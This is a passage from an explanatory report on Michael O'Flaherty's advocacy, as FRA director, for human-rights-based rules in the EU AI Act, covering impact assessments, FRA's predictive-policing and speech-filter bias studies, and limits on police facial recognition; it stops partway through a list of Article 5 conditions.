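# Michael O'Flaherty's advocacy for rights-based regulation in the EU AI Act negotiations

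## O'Flaherty's role and his case for regulating AI through human rights

Michael O'Flaherty is an Irish human rights lawyer who directed the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) from 2015 to 2023. According to the Council of Europe's *Biography*, he had earlier sat on the United Nations Human Rights Committee, led the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission and held several posts in the UN's human rights office. During his last years at FRA, the EU drafted and negotiated its Artificial Intelligence Act, which the European Commission describes as the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI. O'Flaherty had no vote on the Act, but he argued in speeches and interviews that it should rest on binding human rights, that risky AI systems need repeated testing, and that strong independent bodies should oversee them.

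### What FRA and its director can do

The EU founded FRA in 2007 as an independent body based in Vienna, according to FRA's *Who we are*. Its founding law, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 168/2007* (2007), requires it to provide expertise on fundamental rights, the human rights that EU law protects, chiefly through the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The agency advises the EU institutions, and also member states when they apply EU law. It collects data, runs surveys and publishes reports and opinions. It does not handle individual complaints and may not say whether an EU act is lawful or whether a member state has broken the treaties.

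FRA's conclusions, opinions and reports may deal with a Commission proposal, or with a position an institution takes while negotiating a law, only if that institution asks. Governments kept this rule when they revised the agency's mandate in the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/555* (2022), a year into the AI Act negotiations, but extended its remit to police cooperation and criminal justice. FRA published its main report on AI and fundamental rights in December 2020, four months before the Commission proposed the Act, so there was no proposal for the restriction to cover. After the proposal, the agency could still study how algorithms behave in practice, and its director could still give speeches, which the restriction does not mention.

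The director's powers are modest. FRA's Management Board, mostly independent experts appointed by the member states, chooses the director from a Commission shortlist after Parliament and the Council give their views. He works independently, answers to the board and attends its meetings without a vote. Parliament or the Council can call him to a hearing at any time.

O'Flaherty therefore relied mainly on persuasion, which makes his influence hard to measure. Others also usually made the same demands. According to DataEthics' *European AI is Human Made, Fed and Driven*, many speakers at the conference where FRA launched its 2020 report proposed mandatory rights assessments and stronger oversight bodies. A match between one of his demands and the final text therefore does not show that he caused it.

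### The Act's path and its risk pyramid

The Commission published its bill on 21 April 2021, after three years of preparation that began with an expert group in 2018. The Council of the EU, in which national governments sit, adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The three institutions then settled the text in a trilogue, the closed negotiation over an EU law's final wording. They reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, according to the timeline in the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*. Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

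O'Flaherty's term at FRA ended on 15 December 2023 (FRA, 2023), less than a week after the deal on the AI Act. He was therefore at FRA throughout the negotiations but left before the formal votes. In January 2024 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe elected him Commissioner for Human Rights for a single six-year term, starting on 1 April. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and is the wider organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights. It had been negotiating its own AI treaty, which it adopted on 17 May 2024 (Reichel, 2024). In November 2024 O'Flaherty told Euronews (2024) that he was making Ukraine his priority.

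The Act sorts AI by what people do with it, into four levels of risk that officials usually draw as a pyramid:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The EU bans these uses outright. Social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour or character, is one.
- **High risk.** The Act permits these uses under strict duties. They include software that sorts job applications, scores exams, rates borrowers or examines visa applications.
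- **Limited risk.** Chatbots and systems that generate content carry a duty of transparency, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or its products.
- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters and video games belong here, and the Act sets no rules for them.

Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems. The provider, the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market, must assess and reduce risks, use good-quality data, keep logs and documentation, and make human oversight possible. These duties do not yet apply. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys.

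### From human rights to a duty to regulate

O'Flaherty set out his reasoning most concisely in November 2022, in an interview with Ian Martin of Forbes at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. The transcript is FRA's *Automating Human Rights?* (2022). He began by saying that algorithms affect freedom of expression, assembly and movement, as well as welfare, work, healthcare and education. He accepted that people think of privacy first because AI runs on data, but said that what an authority does with the data can damage other rights too. If the police use facial recognition, for example, a person who does not want to be recorded may avoid certain streets and think twice about whom he meets, and so lose some freedom of movement and association.

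His other regular example was the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a biased algorithm and demanded money back from thousands of people, with ethnic minorities hit hardest. He concluded that an overseer has to recognise discrimination in a welfare system as readily as it recognises a data breach.

European states have signed human rights treaties, the best known being the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires them to protect people's rights. O'Flaherty argues that if AI affects those rights, the state "has no choice, it has to regulate", and that the only open question is what good regulation looks like.

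But private companies build much of the technology, and the treaties are addressed to states. O'Flaherty (2020) had addressed this problem two years earlier in *Doing AI the European way*, his opening speech to the online conference that FRA held with the German Presidency of the Council on 14 December 2020. He said that AI "is not magic" and that existing human rights law applies to it directly because humans make it, feed it and drive it. He also said that the state has the duty to apply that law even where a private firm runs the system. In practice, a legislature has to turn the treaty duty into obligations that bind companies.

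The weakest step in O'Flaherty's argument is the move from a duty to protect people to a duty to pass a new law. A state can also protect people by enforcing existing laws. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal in London found police use of facial recognition in Cardiff unlawful, partly because not enough had been done to rule out bias, AFP reported. The judges did not need an AI statute to reach that ruling. O'Flaherty's reply, in FRA's 2020 report, was that "technology moves quicker than the law."

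The Commission's more specific reason is that existing law offers some protection, but often nobody can find out why an AI system reached a decision. A rejected job applicant, for example, may be unable to tell whether the system treated her unfairly. O'Flaherty's insistence on transparency suggests that he shared this view. The problem is a good reason to create new documentation and disclosure duties, but it less clearly supports everything else he wanted in the Act, and each demand needs its own evidence.

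### Why human rights and not ethics

Ethics offered a rival framework to human rights. The expert group that began the EU's work on AI produced ethics guidelines in 2019, and many companies and governments wrote similar documents. In *Protecting Human Rights in the Digital Age*, a speech he gave in Dublin on 26 September 2023, O'Flaherty complained that ethics still dominated the discussion. He called ethics inherently subjective, since people can disagree about what is right, and therefore "malleable", so that people can steer it towards the outcome they want. He thought human rights were a sturdier basis because states negotiated these standards together, have since reaffirmed them and are bound by them, and because national and international courts uphold them. He wanted to put rights at the centre without displacing ethics.

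But rights need interpretation too, as O'Flaherty openly acknowledged. He told his Dublin audience that human rights law is rarely about absolutes and allows governments to restrict rights for the public good, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic, "sometimes maybe a bit too enthusiastically". In Lisbon he had argued that AI in policing, under proper control, serves the human right not to be killed. So a police chief who wants cameras on a square and a campaigner who wants them taken down can both appeal to human rights, and they cannot settle the dispute by reading the Convention. Somebody has to weigh the two claims, which involves the same kind of moral judgement that O'Flaherty found too pliable in ethics.

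The contrast he drew is therefore overstated as a claim about content, but much stronger as a claim about procedure. When a court weighs two rights, it has to give reasons, later courts take account of those reasons, and the losing side must comply. The Cardiff case required plenty of judgement and still ended in a ruling against the police. If a company's ethics board reached the same conclusion, the company could ignore it.

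David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, had proposed similar roles for human rights law and ethics in 2018. In the passage that the Global Campus of Human Rights quotes, he says that human rights law supplies the fundamental rules and that ethics may help develop the content of those rules.

Courts, however, are slow and usually rule after the harm, one case at a time. Until they rule, an engineer who asks what non-discrimination requires of a recruitment tool will not get a precise answer. O'Flaherty conceded much of this in Dublin, where he said that human rights specialists had been great on the rhetoric but less good at explaining how their standards apply to AI in practice. He gave this as one reason they had been marginal in the debate.

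### Two lists of seven

O'Flaherty tried to fill that gap with lists. He closed his December 2020 speech with seven conclusions, and in his Dublin speech of September 2023 he proposed seven elements for anyone drafting an AI law.

| | December 2020 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Industry values AI mostly for efficiency, so its mistakes need monitoring | Comprehensive law without loopholes |
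| 2 | AI engages all human rights | Human rights testing of high-risk applications |
| 3 | Industry knows little about rights other than privacy | Strong, skilled and well-resourced oversight |
| 4 | Mandatory risk assessment across all applications | A path to a remedy for every violation |
| 5 | A role for existing rights bodies in risk assessment | Transparency |
| 6 | Better access to remedies | Continuous dialogue, including with civil society |
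| 7 | Transparency | Resistance to the claim that rules stifle innovation |

O'Flaherty's 2020 and 2023 lists both include remedies, transparency and the point about all human rights, which by 2023 had become part of the demand for a comprehensive law. Most of the other points changed, mainly because by 2023 there was a draft text to argue over. In 2020 he was presenting research, which included some 100 interviews, and two of his seven points describe what FRA had found in industry. In Dublin he was speaking to people in the middle of drafting, and his demands were much more specific. He wanted a broad definition of AI and rules for both the state and the private sector, including small and medium-sized companies.

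His position changed most on assessment. In 2020 he wanted it to be mandatory for every application, with the depth depending on the risk. In 2023 he asked for testing of high-risk applications only, though he now insisted that it be repeated and take place in the setting where the system will operate. The Commission had introduced its pyramid in the meantime, and he had welcomed it in Lisbon as a way of leaving harmless uses alone. Limiting testing to high-risk applications was a real concession, because a harmful system placed in the wrong class then escapes testing altogether. That may be why closing loopholes came first on the new list.

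O'Flaherty also gave national human rights bodies a smaller role in his later speech, in Dublin. In 2020 he wanted governments to empower them to carry out risk assessments, or at least to monitor the assessments. In Dublin he called these bodies neglected and asked that they join the dialogue, but for oversight he demanded human rights specialists inside whatever system the legislators set up.

### The innovation objection

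The last item on the Dublin list answers an argument that O'Flaherty said he heard very often after speaking. Martin had asked him in Lisbon how Europe could protect rights and still compete when companies in the United States face fewer constraints on their use of data and companies in China seem to face almost none. The worry is plausible because a European start-up with a tool for screening job applicants has to pay for risk assessment, documentation and logging before it sells anything, while a rival elsewhere can spend that time winning customers.

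O'Flaherty began by asking for proof and said he was "not convinced at all". The request is fair, but his own case needs proof too.

His strongest reply was the pyramid, because most developers have little to fear from the heavy duties if these fall only on high-risk uses. The design of the law supports him, and so do the estimates of people close to it. Jedidiah Bracy reported that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, expected 80 to 90 percent of AI activity to fall outside the regulation. The Commission likewise says the vast majority of systems now in use pose minimal risk. But these estimates come from the law's sponsors, and they don't measure what the duties cost the start-up with the screening tool.

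EU legislators later took some account of that cost. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties and extended certain simplified requirements, such as lighter technical documentation, from small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones. The Commission explained that companies should have standards and other support in place before the rules apply.

He also pointed to sandboxes, programmes in which developers test a system under a regulator's supervision. He welcomed Spain's promotion of them during its Council presidency in 2023, on the condition that participants use them to find solutions and never to negotiate the rights standards. He offered no results from sandboxes to show that they speed up innovation or that regulators uphold those standards in them. The EU's 2026 amendments open sandboxes to more companies and add one at EU level.

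His remaining reply was a prediction that people will prefer AI that respects human rights because it will be more trustworthy, and that it will win "in the long game." The Commission had made the same prediction when it proposed the Act, and Euronews (2021) observed at the time that this thinking had yet to produce results. O'Flaherty said in Dublin that he had not seen anyone push back convincingly against the link between rights and trust, but this falls short of evidence that buyers will act on it.

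One of his own examples counts against this argument. He told Martin that when a large FRA survey asked Europeans whether they would rather have a machine or a police officer check their status at an airport, 90 percent trusted the machine more. He called that trust "completely misplaced". But if people trust a system whether or not it deserves it, a company gains little in the market by making a trustworthy one. A rights-respecting product would have an advantage only if customers could tell it apart from others, perhaps through public testing or a label they believed.

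Later research offers some support for the related claim that regulation can level the playing field. FRA interviewed people about high-risk AI in 2024, around the time the EU adopted the Act. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (van der Have, 2025) reports that interviewees were uncertain about the new rules but also saw a chance of fairer competition. This would benefit careful companies inside the EU, where they would no longer have to compete with careless ones, but it would not help them against competitors in markets where the Act does not apply.

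O'Flaherty told Martin that Europe would have to regulate AI even if trustworthy AI turned out to be no more successful, because it has a duty to protect its people online as much as offline. On this view, evidence about competitiveness could change how heavy the rules for a particular use should be, but a state would still need to have some.

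## Fundamental rights impact assessments and repeated testing

O'Flaherty wanted the law to require organisations to check how an AI system affects people's rights, before and throughout its use. FRA's *Test algorithms for bias to avoid discrimination* (2022) quotes his call for "a system for assessing and mitigating bias before and while using algorithms". In his foreword to FRA's *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), he wrote that people should always test applications "in the context of their use", because an algorithm that helps in one setting may be unfit for another.

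Fundamental rights impact assessments and repeated testing go beyond ordinary product testing. A manufacturer can test one kettle and sell thousands of identical ones because a kettle works much the same in every kitchen. O'Flaherty claimed that the same AI software, by contrast, can be harmless in one city and discriminatory in another.

He was less consistent about which systems he meant. A week before the 2022 report came out, he said in *Video blog by Michael O'Flaherty* (O'Flaherty, 2022) that people must "test, test, test" AI constantly, whatever they use it for. The report's formal request to legislators was narrower. FRA asked them to require both providers and users (the draft law's word for deployers) to assess high-risk algorithms regularly. O'Flaherty took a similar position in Dublin the following September.

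The case for requiring assessments came from the 100 or so interviews that researchers held in Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain for FRA's 2020 report. They found that organisations wanted AI mainly for efficiency and knew little about rights other than privacy. O'Flaherty listed the same findings in his speech that December. Such organisations have no obvious reason to look for harm unless they are required to. Parliament had this research early on, and its special committee on AI listed the report among the documents for a hearing on bias on 30 November 2021, according to the European Parliament's *AIDA hearing on "AI and Bias"* (2021). FRA's *European Parliament hearing on AI bias* announced that the agency's director would speak there.

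### How a feedback loop works

A careful check can find bias that is present when a company sells a system, but bias can also grow during use. FRA's example was predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen and the police send patrols there. This can create a feedback loop, in which the system's predictions shape the data that later update it.

Suppose that two districts, North and South, each have 100 crimes a week, and that the police have ten patrols to share between them.

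1. Out of habit, the police start with two patrols in North and eight in South. Each patrol detects five crimes a week, so the police record 10 crimes in North and 40 in South.
2. The software compares these figures and recommends moving a patrol to South. With one patrol in North and nine in South, the police record 5 crimes and 45.
3. The gap has widened, so the software recommends moving the last patrol too. The police now record no crimes in North and 50 in South.

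By the third week, North looks free of crime, although 100 crimes still happen there every week. This happens without anyone entering a false record, because the police find crime only where they look and the software treats the crimes they find as the total.

Calls from the public can correct the error. Suppose that 30 victims in each district report a crime every week, and that the software now divides patrols in proportion to recorded crime. In the first week, police record 40 crimes in North and 70 in the other district, so North gets 3.6 patrols instead of two. Over the following weeks, the split approaches five each. But if people in North distrust the police and only 10 of the 30 victims there report, the split settles at 2.5 patrols for North and 7.5 for the other district.

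The software is identical in both cases. A developer who inspects it before sale cannot tell which result a city will get, because that depends on how willing the residents are to call the police.

### FRA's simulated city

FRA simulated a more elaborate version of this process with artificial crime data. The first simulation had two districts with the same true crime rate but began with a biased split of patrols, 20 percent in one and 80 percent in the other. When the program sent patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed the same. When FRA used naive Bayes, a simple machine learning method, every patrol ended up in the second district after about 40 weeks.

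Even with equal crime and equal initial patrols in both districts, naive Bayes ended up sending all the patrols to one of them. Chance decided which, because the method amplified random variation in the records. In ten runs, each district ended up with all the patrols five times. Some runs took 75 weeks to reach this point and one took more than 400, or nearly eight years. This result is FRA's best evidence for repeated testing, since an inspector who examined such a system at launch might have found nothing wrong with it.

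In the second simulation, police concentrated on the neighbourhoods, out of 25, with the highest predicted crime. All 25 had the same true crime rate, but the historical records showed higher rates in five. After a simulated year, the predictions had risen for those five and fallen for the rest. FRA then started again with historical records that matched the true crime rates. The program still came to overestimate crime in the areas it ranked highest, so cleaning up the data before launch would not have been enough to prevent the problem.

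These results depend on FRA's assumptions. It assumed that the police record only a third of crimes and that a police visit makes detection five times as likely. It also let the program allocate patrols without human intervention, whereas a real commander would probably notice if half the city had not seen a police officer for a month. FRA acknowledged that real policing is much more complex. The simulations show that feedback loops form easily when nobody intervenes, but not how often this happens in European police forces. FRA could not easily study that, because detailed crime data are hard to get in the EU and companies keep their algorithms secret.

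FRA had some success with regularisation, which also supports checks before sale because developers can build it in from the start. Regularisation is a mathematical limit that stops a model from making extreme predictions. Someone still has to choose how tight the limit should be, because a loose one allows feedback loops and a very tight one makes the predictions useless.

### Offensive speech in three languages

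FRA's other experiment tested software that detects offensive posts. The researchers built their own models in English, German and Italian from publicly available data, then fed them invented sentences and changed one word at a time. If a model rates "I am Muslim" as more offensive than "I am Buddhist", the changed word must be the reason.

| Language | Words that often led the models to rate harmless text as offensive |
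|---|---|
| English | Muslim, gay, Jew |
| German | Muslim, foreigner, Roma |
| Italian | Muslims, Africans, Jews, foreigners, Roma, Nigerians |

The models had learned from text containing a lot of hatred against these groups, so they treated the groups' names as signs of hatred. The Italian models also rated the feminine word for a Muslim more negatively than the masculine one. Some of the bias came from ready-made language models that FRA had adapted, of a kind that large companies often develop.

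These results support compulsory testing better than they support repeated testing, because a speech filter can be tried on a list of sentences before it goes into service. They also support testing in context, because a company that tests its filter only in English learns little about how it will treat people who write in Italian. FRA did not test the filters that platforms use, so the experiment gives no error rates for them.

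O'Flaherty's later demand covered only high-risk systems, which left out speech filters because content moderation is not one of the Act's high-risk areas. Half of FRA's own evidence concerned these filters. The EU regulates online platforms mainly through a separate law, the Digital Services Act.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

O'Flaherty cited the Dutch benefits scandal as an example of harm to real people. In 2020 it emerged that the tax authorities' algorithms had wrongly labelled around 26,000 parents as fraudsters in their applications for childcare benefit. (This figure comes from the report itself; his foreword mentions only "hundreds of innocent families".) The families had to pay back large sums, which caused them severe financial and psychological difficulties. The data protection authority concluded that the processing was discriminatory.

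The case supports O'Flaherty's point about context. A wrong fraud label does little damage if an official checks it and deletes it, but here the tax authorities acted on it and demanded the money, which did enormous damage. A developer who tested only the accuracy of the labels would have missed much of this, since the consequences depended on the authorities' own procedures. It is less clear that a mandatory assessment would have prevented the scandal, because the tax authorities would have written it themselves and might have missed the same problems.

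### From the Commission's draft to Article 27

The Commission's 2021 draft put the main burden on providers. They had to run a risk management system that covered fundamental rights and, before selling an AI system, check that it met the law's requirements (a conformity assessment). Providers of systems that keep learning after sale also had to address feedback loops, a requirement that predates FRA's simulation by 20 months. But the draft did not require organisations using a system, such as a tax office or police force, to assess whose rights it might harm.

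Parliament tried to fill this gap in June 2023 with a proposed Article 29a. Almost every deployer of a high-risk system would have had to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before using it. Larger deployers would also have had to involve affected groups and bodies such as equality authorities, and give them six weeks to respond. A deployer that could not find a way to reduce the risks would have had to refrain from using the system.

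The Council's position did not require deployers to assess the impact of their systems on fundamental rights, so the trilogue had to settle whether any deployers should do so, and which ones. The result, Article 27, lies between the Council's position and Parliament's. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, it covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services such as education, healthcare or housing, and certain others such as banks and insurers. For banks and insurers, the duty applies to systems that rate borrowers or price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Article 27* exempts systems for critical infrastructure, such as those that help run road traffic or the water supply.

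This list does not include ordinary private employers. Recruitment software is high-risk, and its provider has duties, but a company that uses it to reject job applicants does not have to write a FRIA. Parliament's text would have required the company to write one.

Deployers that do fall under Article 27 must describe:

- how they will use the system in their work
- how long and how often they will use it
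- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- what specific harm those people could suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

Deployers must then send the results of the assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems. The final text dropped both the compulsory consultation and the rule against using a system whose risks the deployer cannot reduce.

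This meets much of O'Flaherty's demand for assessment in context, since the questions concern a particular organisation and the people it deals with. It does less to ensure repeated testing, because the duty applies to the first use of a system, and the deployer must update the assessment only if it considers that one of the answers has changed or is out of date. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. In a feedback loop, all six answers could stay the same for years while the predictions drifted. Article 27 also requires a written description of risks but does not require the deployer to measure what the system produces.

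The Act places most of the repeated checking on providers, who must keep their risk management up to date throughout a system's life and monitor its performance after sale. Deployers are best placed to see a system's local effects but have a lighter duty to keep testing for them. They must monitor how the system operates and report problems to the provider. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum and that public authorities in the member states may ask for more.

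Data protection law was also a practical obstacle to testing. Checking whether a system treats ethnic minorities worse requires knowing who belongs to one, and the law tightly restricts the use of such information. The 2021 draft gave providers of high-risk systems a limited permission to process it. FRA supported this in 2022, with safeguards, and said that users of AI might need such data too. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, extended the permission to deployers where strictly necessary. It mentions cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, but does not require deployers to run the tests.

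### Does it duplicate data protection assessments?

Many organisations already have to write a data protection impact assessment before they process personal data in risky ways. *EU AI Act unpacked*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, suggests that this assessment inspired the FRIA. Critics can reasonably ask why a hospital should write both. Their objection has a good legal basis, because EU data protection law requires organisations to consider risks to people's "rights and freedoms" in general, not just to their privacy. The Dutch case also supports the objection, since a data protection authority identified the discrimination.

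The reply is that organisations read the existing duty narrowly. FRA's interviewees in 2020 mostly thought about privacy, even though the law already required them to consider more than that. An exam board could store pupils' data securely, delete it on time and still use software that gives some of them the wrong grade. activeMind.legal, another law firm, notes that a data protection assessment can cover only part of what Article 27 requires.

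Legislators accepted that the FRIA overlaps with the data protection assessment, and the original Article 27 said that the FRIA should complement it. Since the 2026 amendments, a deployer may refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them into the FRIA. This saves work without removing any of the questions, and it seems a sensible answer to the objection. But a busy official may copy the privacy analysis and write very little about anything else.

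### The high-risk filter

All of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6(3), a provider may decide that its system is not high-risk, even in a listed area such as employment or asylum, if the system poses no significant risk of harm. This exemption can cover a system that, for example, performs only "a narrow procedural task" or does preparatory work for a human decision. It does not cover systems that profile individuals.

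The filter is sensible because, without it, a program that sorts applications by date could face the same rules as one that ranks the applicants, and O'Flaherty himself wanted the law to leave harmless uses alone. But the provider decides whether the filter applies, and it benefits from a lenient answer. If the provider applies the filter, the deployer doesn't have to write a FRIA either.

FRA's 2025 study of high-risk AI gives the example of software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish where she comes from. If the software is wrong and an official does not correct the error, she could lose her right to asylum. A provider might still call the software's task preparatory, because the official makes the final decision. Some people FRA interviewed about the system disagreed over whether it was high-risk.

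Providers that use the filter must register the system in an EU database, though less information is public for systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control. The 2026 amendments kept this requirement but no longer make providers summarise their reasons for using the filter when they register. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment. FRA wants the Commission to interpret the filter narrowly and to use its power under the Act to delete any conditions that providers abuse.

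### Current practice and the delayed start

FRA's 2025 study also shows that organisations are far from doing what O'Flaherty asked. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the agency held 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts about systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. It found that none of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mainly at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias.

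Awareness of discrimination had improved since 2020, but this did not necessarily lead to better assessments. Other rights were still rarely mentioned. Nobody working in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Many relied on human oversight to prevent harm, although people tend to trust a computer's output too much.

The study cannot show whether Article 27 works, because its 38 interviews cannot represent all of Europe and took place before the new duties applied. It does support O'Flaherty's view that organisations will not assess risks to fundamental rights properly if left to do so voluntarily. It also suggests that a legal duty will achieve little by itself, because an official who has never thought about the presumption of innocence will not write about it when filling in the risk section of a form. Several interviewees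 asked for templates and training. In late 2025 the EU's AI Office was preparing a template for fundamental rights impact assessments with FRA's help.

The Omnibus also postponed Article 27 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which gives organisations more time to prepare. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the technical standards that providers were waiting for, the one on quality management.

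The high-risk rules will not cover a system already on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that already uses software to look for fraud may therefore not have to carry out its first assessment until almost ten years after the Dutch scandal was exposed.

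## Limits on facial recognition, police and border uses

Impact assessments and tests apply to AI systems that the law allows, so legislators first had to decide whether the police should use facial recognition in public. Many rights organisations wanted a complete ban. In his main public statements on AI from 2019 to 2023, O'Flaherty instead called for conditions on the technology's use.

### What O'Flaherty said

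In a December 2019 video blog, O'Flaherty said that facial recognition "can be socially useful, but it's got to be used properly." He wanted rules that distinguished between its uses in different contexts, a chance for people to question its results, and algorithms that did not discriminate. He did not yet know what kind of regulation Europe needed, but he said it needed a rulebook based on human rights law.

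By November 2022, O'Flaherty was more worried about errors but no more inclined to support a ban. According to FRA's transcript, he told Martin in Lisbon that the errors were no reason to abolish the technology or stop investing in it. He wanted humans "at the very heart of an ongoing review" in any police force that used predictive software, and he defended properly controlled police AI as a protection against terrorist attacks.

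O'Flaherty spoke in Dublin in September 2023, during the trilogue, while negotiators were still arguing about live facial recognition. He warned that AI increases the power of the state and can become a tool of repression in the wrong hands, but none of his seven elements for an AI law mentioned facial recognition. He discussed other parts of the bill freely in the same speech, so FRA's restricted mandate does not explain the omission.

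### How cameras change behaviour

In O'Flaherty's example, a person avoids certain streets and certain company because the police may be recording. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, meaning that people give up something lawful because they fear the consequences. His agency, FRA, had explained the idea more fully in *Facial recognition technology* (2019), which deals mainly with live systems that compare faces on video with a watchlist.

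Suppose a woman wants to join a march against her government and feels safe in the crowd because nobody there knows her name. If the police connect their cameras to a database of faces, she loses that anonymity and may stay at home. She has then lost some of her freedom of assembly and expression, but she has little to take to court because no officer stopped her and no law forbids the march. FRA pointed out that even cameras used only at violent protests may affect people demonstrating peacefully beside the rioters.

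FRA did not measure how often this happens, but relied on legal reasoning and the views of civil society experts. The surveys it cited suggest that most people don't mind police use much. In a 2019 British survey, only 9 percent felt completely uncomfortable with it. But the chilling effect matters most for people with a particular reason to fear identification, such as the woman on the march, and a survey of the general public reveals little about them.

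### Errors in a Berlin test

Facial recognition also makes mistakes. German police tested three programs in parallel in Berlin, and FRA reported how the results depended on the rule for raising an alarm. The last column shows what the error rates would mean at a station with 100,000 passengers a day.

| Alarm rule | Wanted people missed | Other people wrongly flagged | False alarms at the station |
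|---|---|---|---|
| Any one program finds a match | 8.8% | 0.34% | 340 a day |
| All three programs agree | 31.9% | 0.00018% | about 2 in ten days |

The police could therefore either flag hundreds of innocent people a day or miss almost a third of the people they were looking for. The German authorities considered that many false alarms unacceptable. The averages may also hide unequal treatment, because none of the tests FRA described compared results by ethnic origin, sex or age.

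More accurate software would reduce mistaken identifications, but it would not help people who avoid protests because they fear being identified. Cameras that never made a mistake would give them even more reason to stay at home. FRA accepted that several of its concerns would remain even without errors, so testing, O'Flaherty's usual remedy, could not settle the argument about facial recognition in public.

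FRA concluded that live use of facial recognition "should remain exceptional". It wanted to limit such use to terrorism and other serious crime, and to the search for missing people and victims of crime. It found it hard to imagine a case that would justify using the technology on demonstrators. This position was stricter and more specific than anything O'Flaherty said in his own speeches, though still short of a ban.

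### Did 90 percent prefer the machine?

The FRA survey that best fits O'Flaherty's claim about trust in airport machines gives figures much lower than 90 percent. FRA questioned 1,234 travellers at seven border crossings in 2015, and eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the large migration databases, published the results in its *Smart Borders Pilot Project Technical Report Annexes* (2015). The travellers all came from outside the EU, and the largest groups were Russians and Moldovans.

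When asked who should check their documents, 32.1 percent of respondents chose a machine, 33.6 percent chose a border guard, and 26.3 percent had no preference. Moldovans strongly preferred machines, while travellers from Africa and the Americas preferred guards.

A majority, 60.4 percent, did expect automated systems to discriminate less than guards. O'Flaherty may have had this result in mind in November 2023, when he opened his World Economic Forum article *Why we can’t leave AI to the machines* by writing that "most people" had told FRA they would prefer a machine because it would not discriminate against them. The survey supports his claim about discrimination but not his claim about preference. Verfassungsblog's *Public Perceptions Of Biometric Checks And Their Legal Significance* (2025) describes a later survey experiment in five countries that also found no consistent preference for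 automation over human guards.

O'Flaherty called this trust misplaced because of errors in speech filters and predictive policing. An airport gate has an easier task because it compares one traveller with one passport photo in good conditions.

The lower figures weaken his warning about blind trust, but they support his prediction that trustworthy AI will win customers, because people who already have doubts are more likely to look for it. Even so, 46.6 percent of the travellers trusted biometric technology to always identify them correctly, although facial recognition can only estimate the likelihood that two faces belong to the same person.

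### The case for a ban and the case for exceptions

As early as June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly called for a general ban on using AI to recognise faces, voices and other human features in public places. They feared the end of anonymity there, and objected that the police would process huge numbers of people's data to identify a few.

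At the start of the trilogue, more than 100 organisations made a similar demand in Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, asking for a ban on live and later identification in public, by anyone and "without exception". The European networks of equality bodies and national human rights institutions also called for bans on biometric surveillance and predictive policing in a joint statement that Equinet, the equality bodies' network, published during the talks.

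The Commission's bill banned live facial recognition by police, with exceptions for purposes such as finding kidnapping victims or preventing terrorist attacks. Privacy advocates feared that these would lead to further exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament meeting shows facial recognition still at the center*. Parliament voted in June 2023 to remove the exceptions. Its version let police use facial recognition only on recordings, for serious crimes and with a judge's approval, as Biometric Update's *US state, Ireland curb police use of facial recognition* reported. National governments insisted on keeping exceptions for live use.

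The best argument against a complete ban is that it would forbid live facial recognition in urgent cases, even if a judge agreed that it was necessary. If someone abducts a child and the police have her photograph, cameras at railway stations might find her within hours, while a search of recordings might come too late. FRA had also accepted that the technology might help to trace abducted children.

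Supporters of a ban can reply that the police must install the cameras and the software before any child disappears. A passer-by cannot tell whether the system is running on a given day, so it may change her behaviour even when the police are following the rules. A judge who weighs one search at a time will easily miss this harm, because it falls on people outside the case. Its size depends on how often the police use the exceptions and how visible the cameras are. O'Flaherty argued that human rights law allows governments to restrict rights for the public good. This argument is compatible with a system of narrow exceptions, but he did not say which ones he would accept.

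### Live identification under the Act

The final Article 5 bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with exceptions. "Remote" means that the system identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, and "real-time" means with little or no delay. A police force that wants to use an exception must go through several steps:

1. Its country must have passed a law that allows such use. A country may allow fewer exceptions than the Act does, or none.
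2. The police must be looking for a missing person or a victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, trying to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or trying to find a suspect in a serious crime. The Act lists 16 kinds of crime, including murder, rape and armed robbery, and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.
3. The police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency they may register it afterwards.
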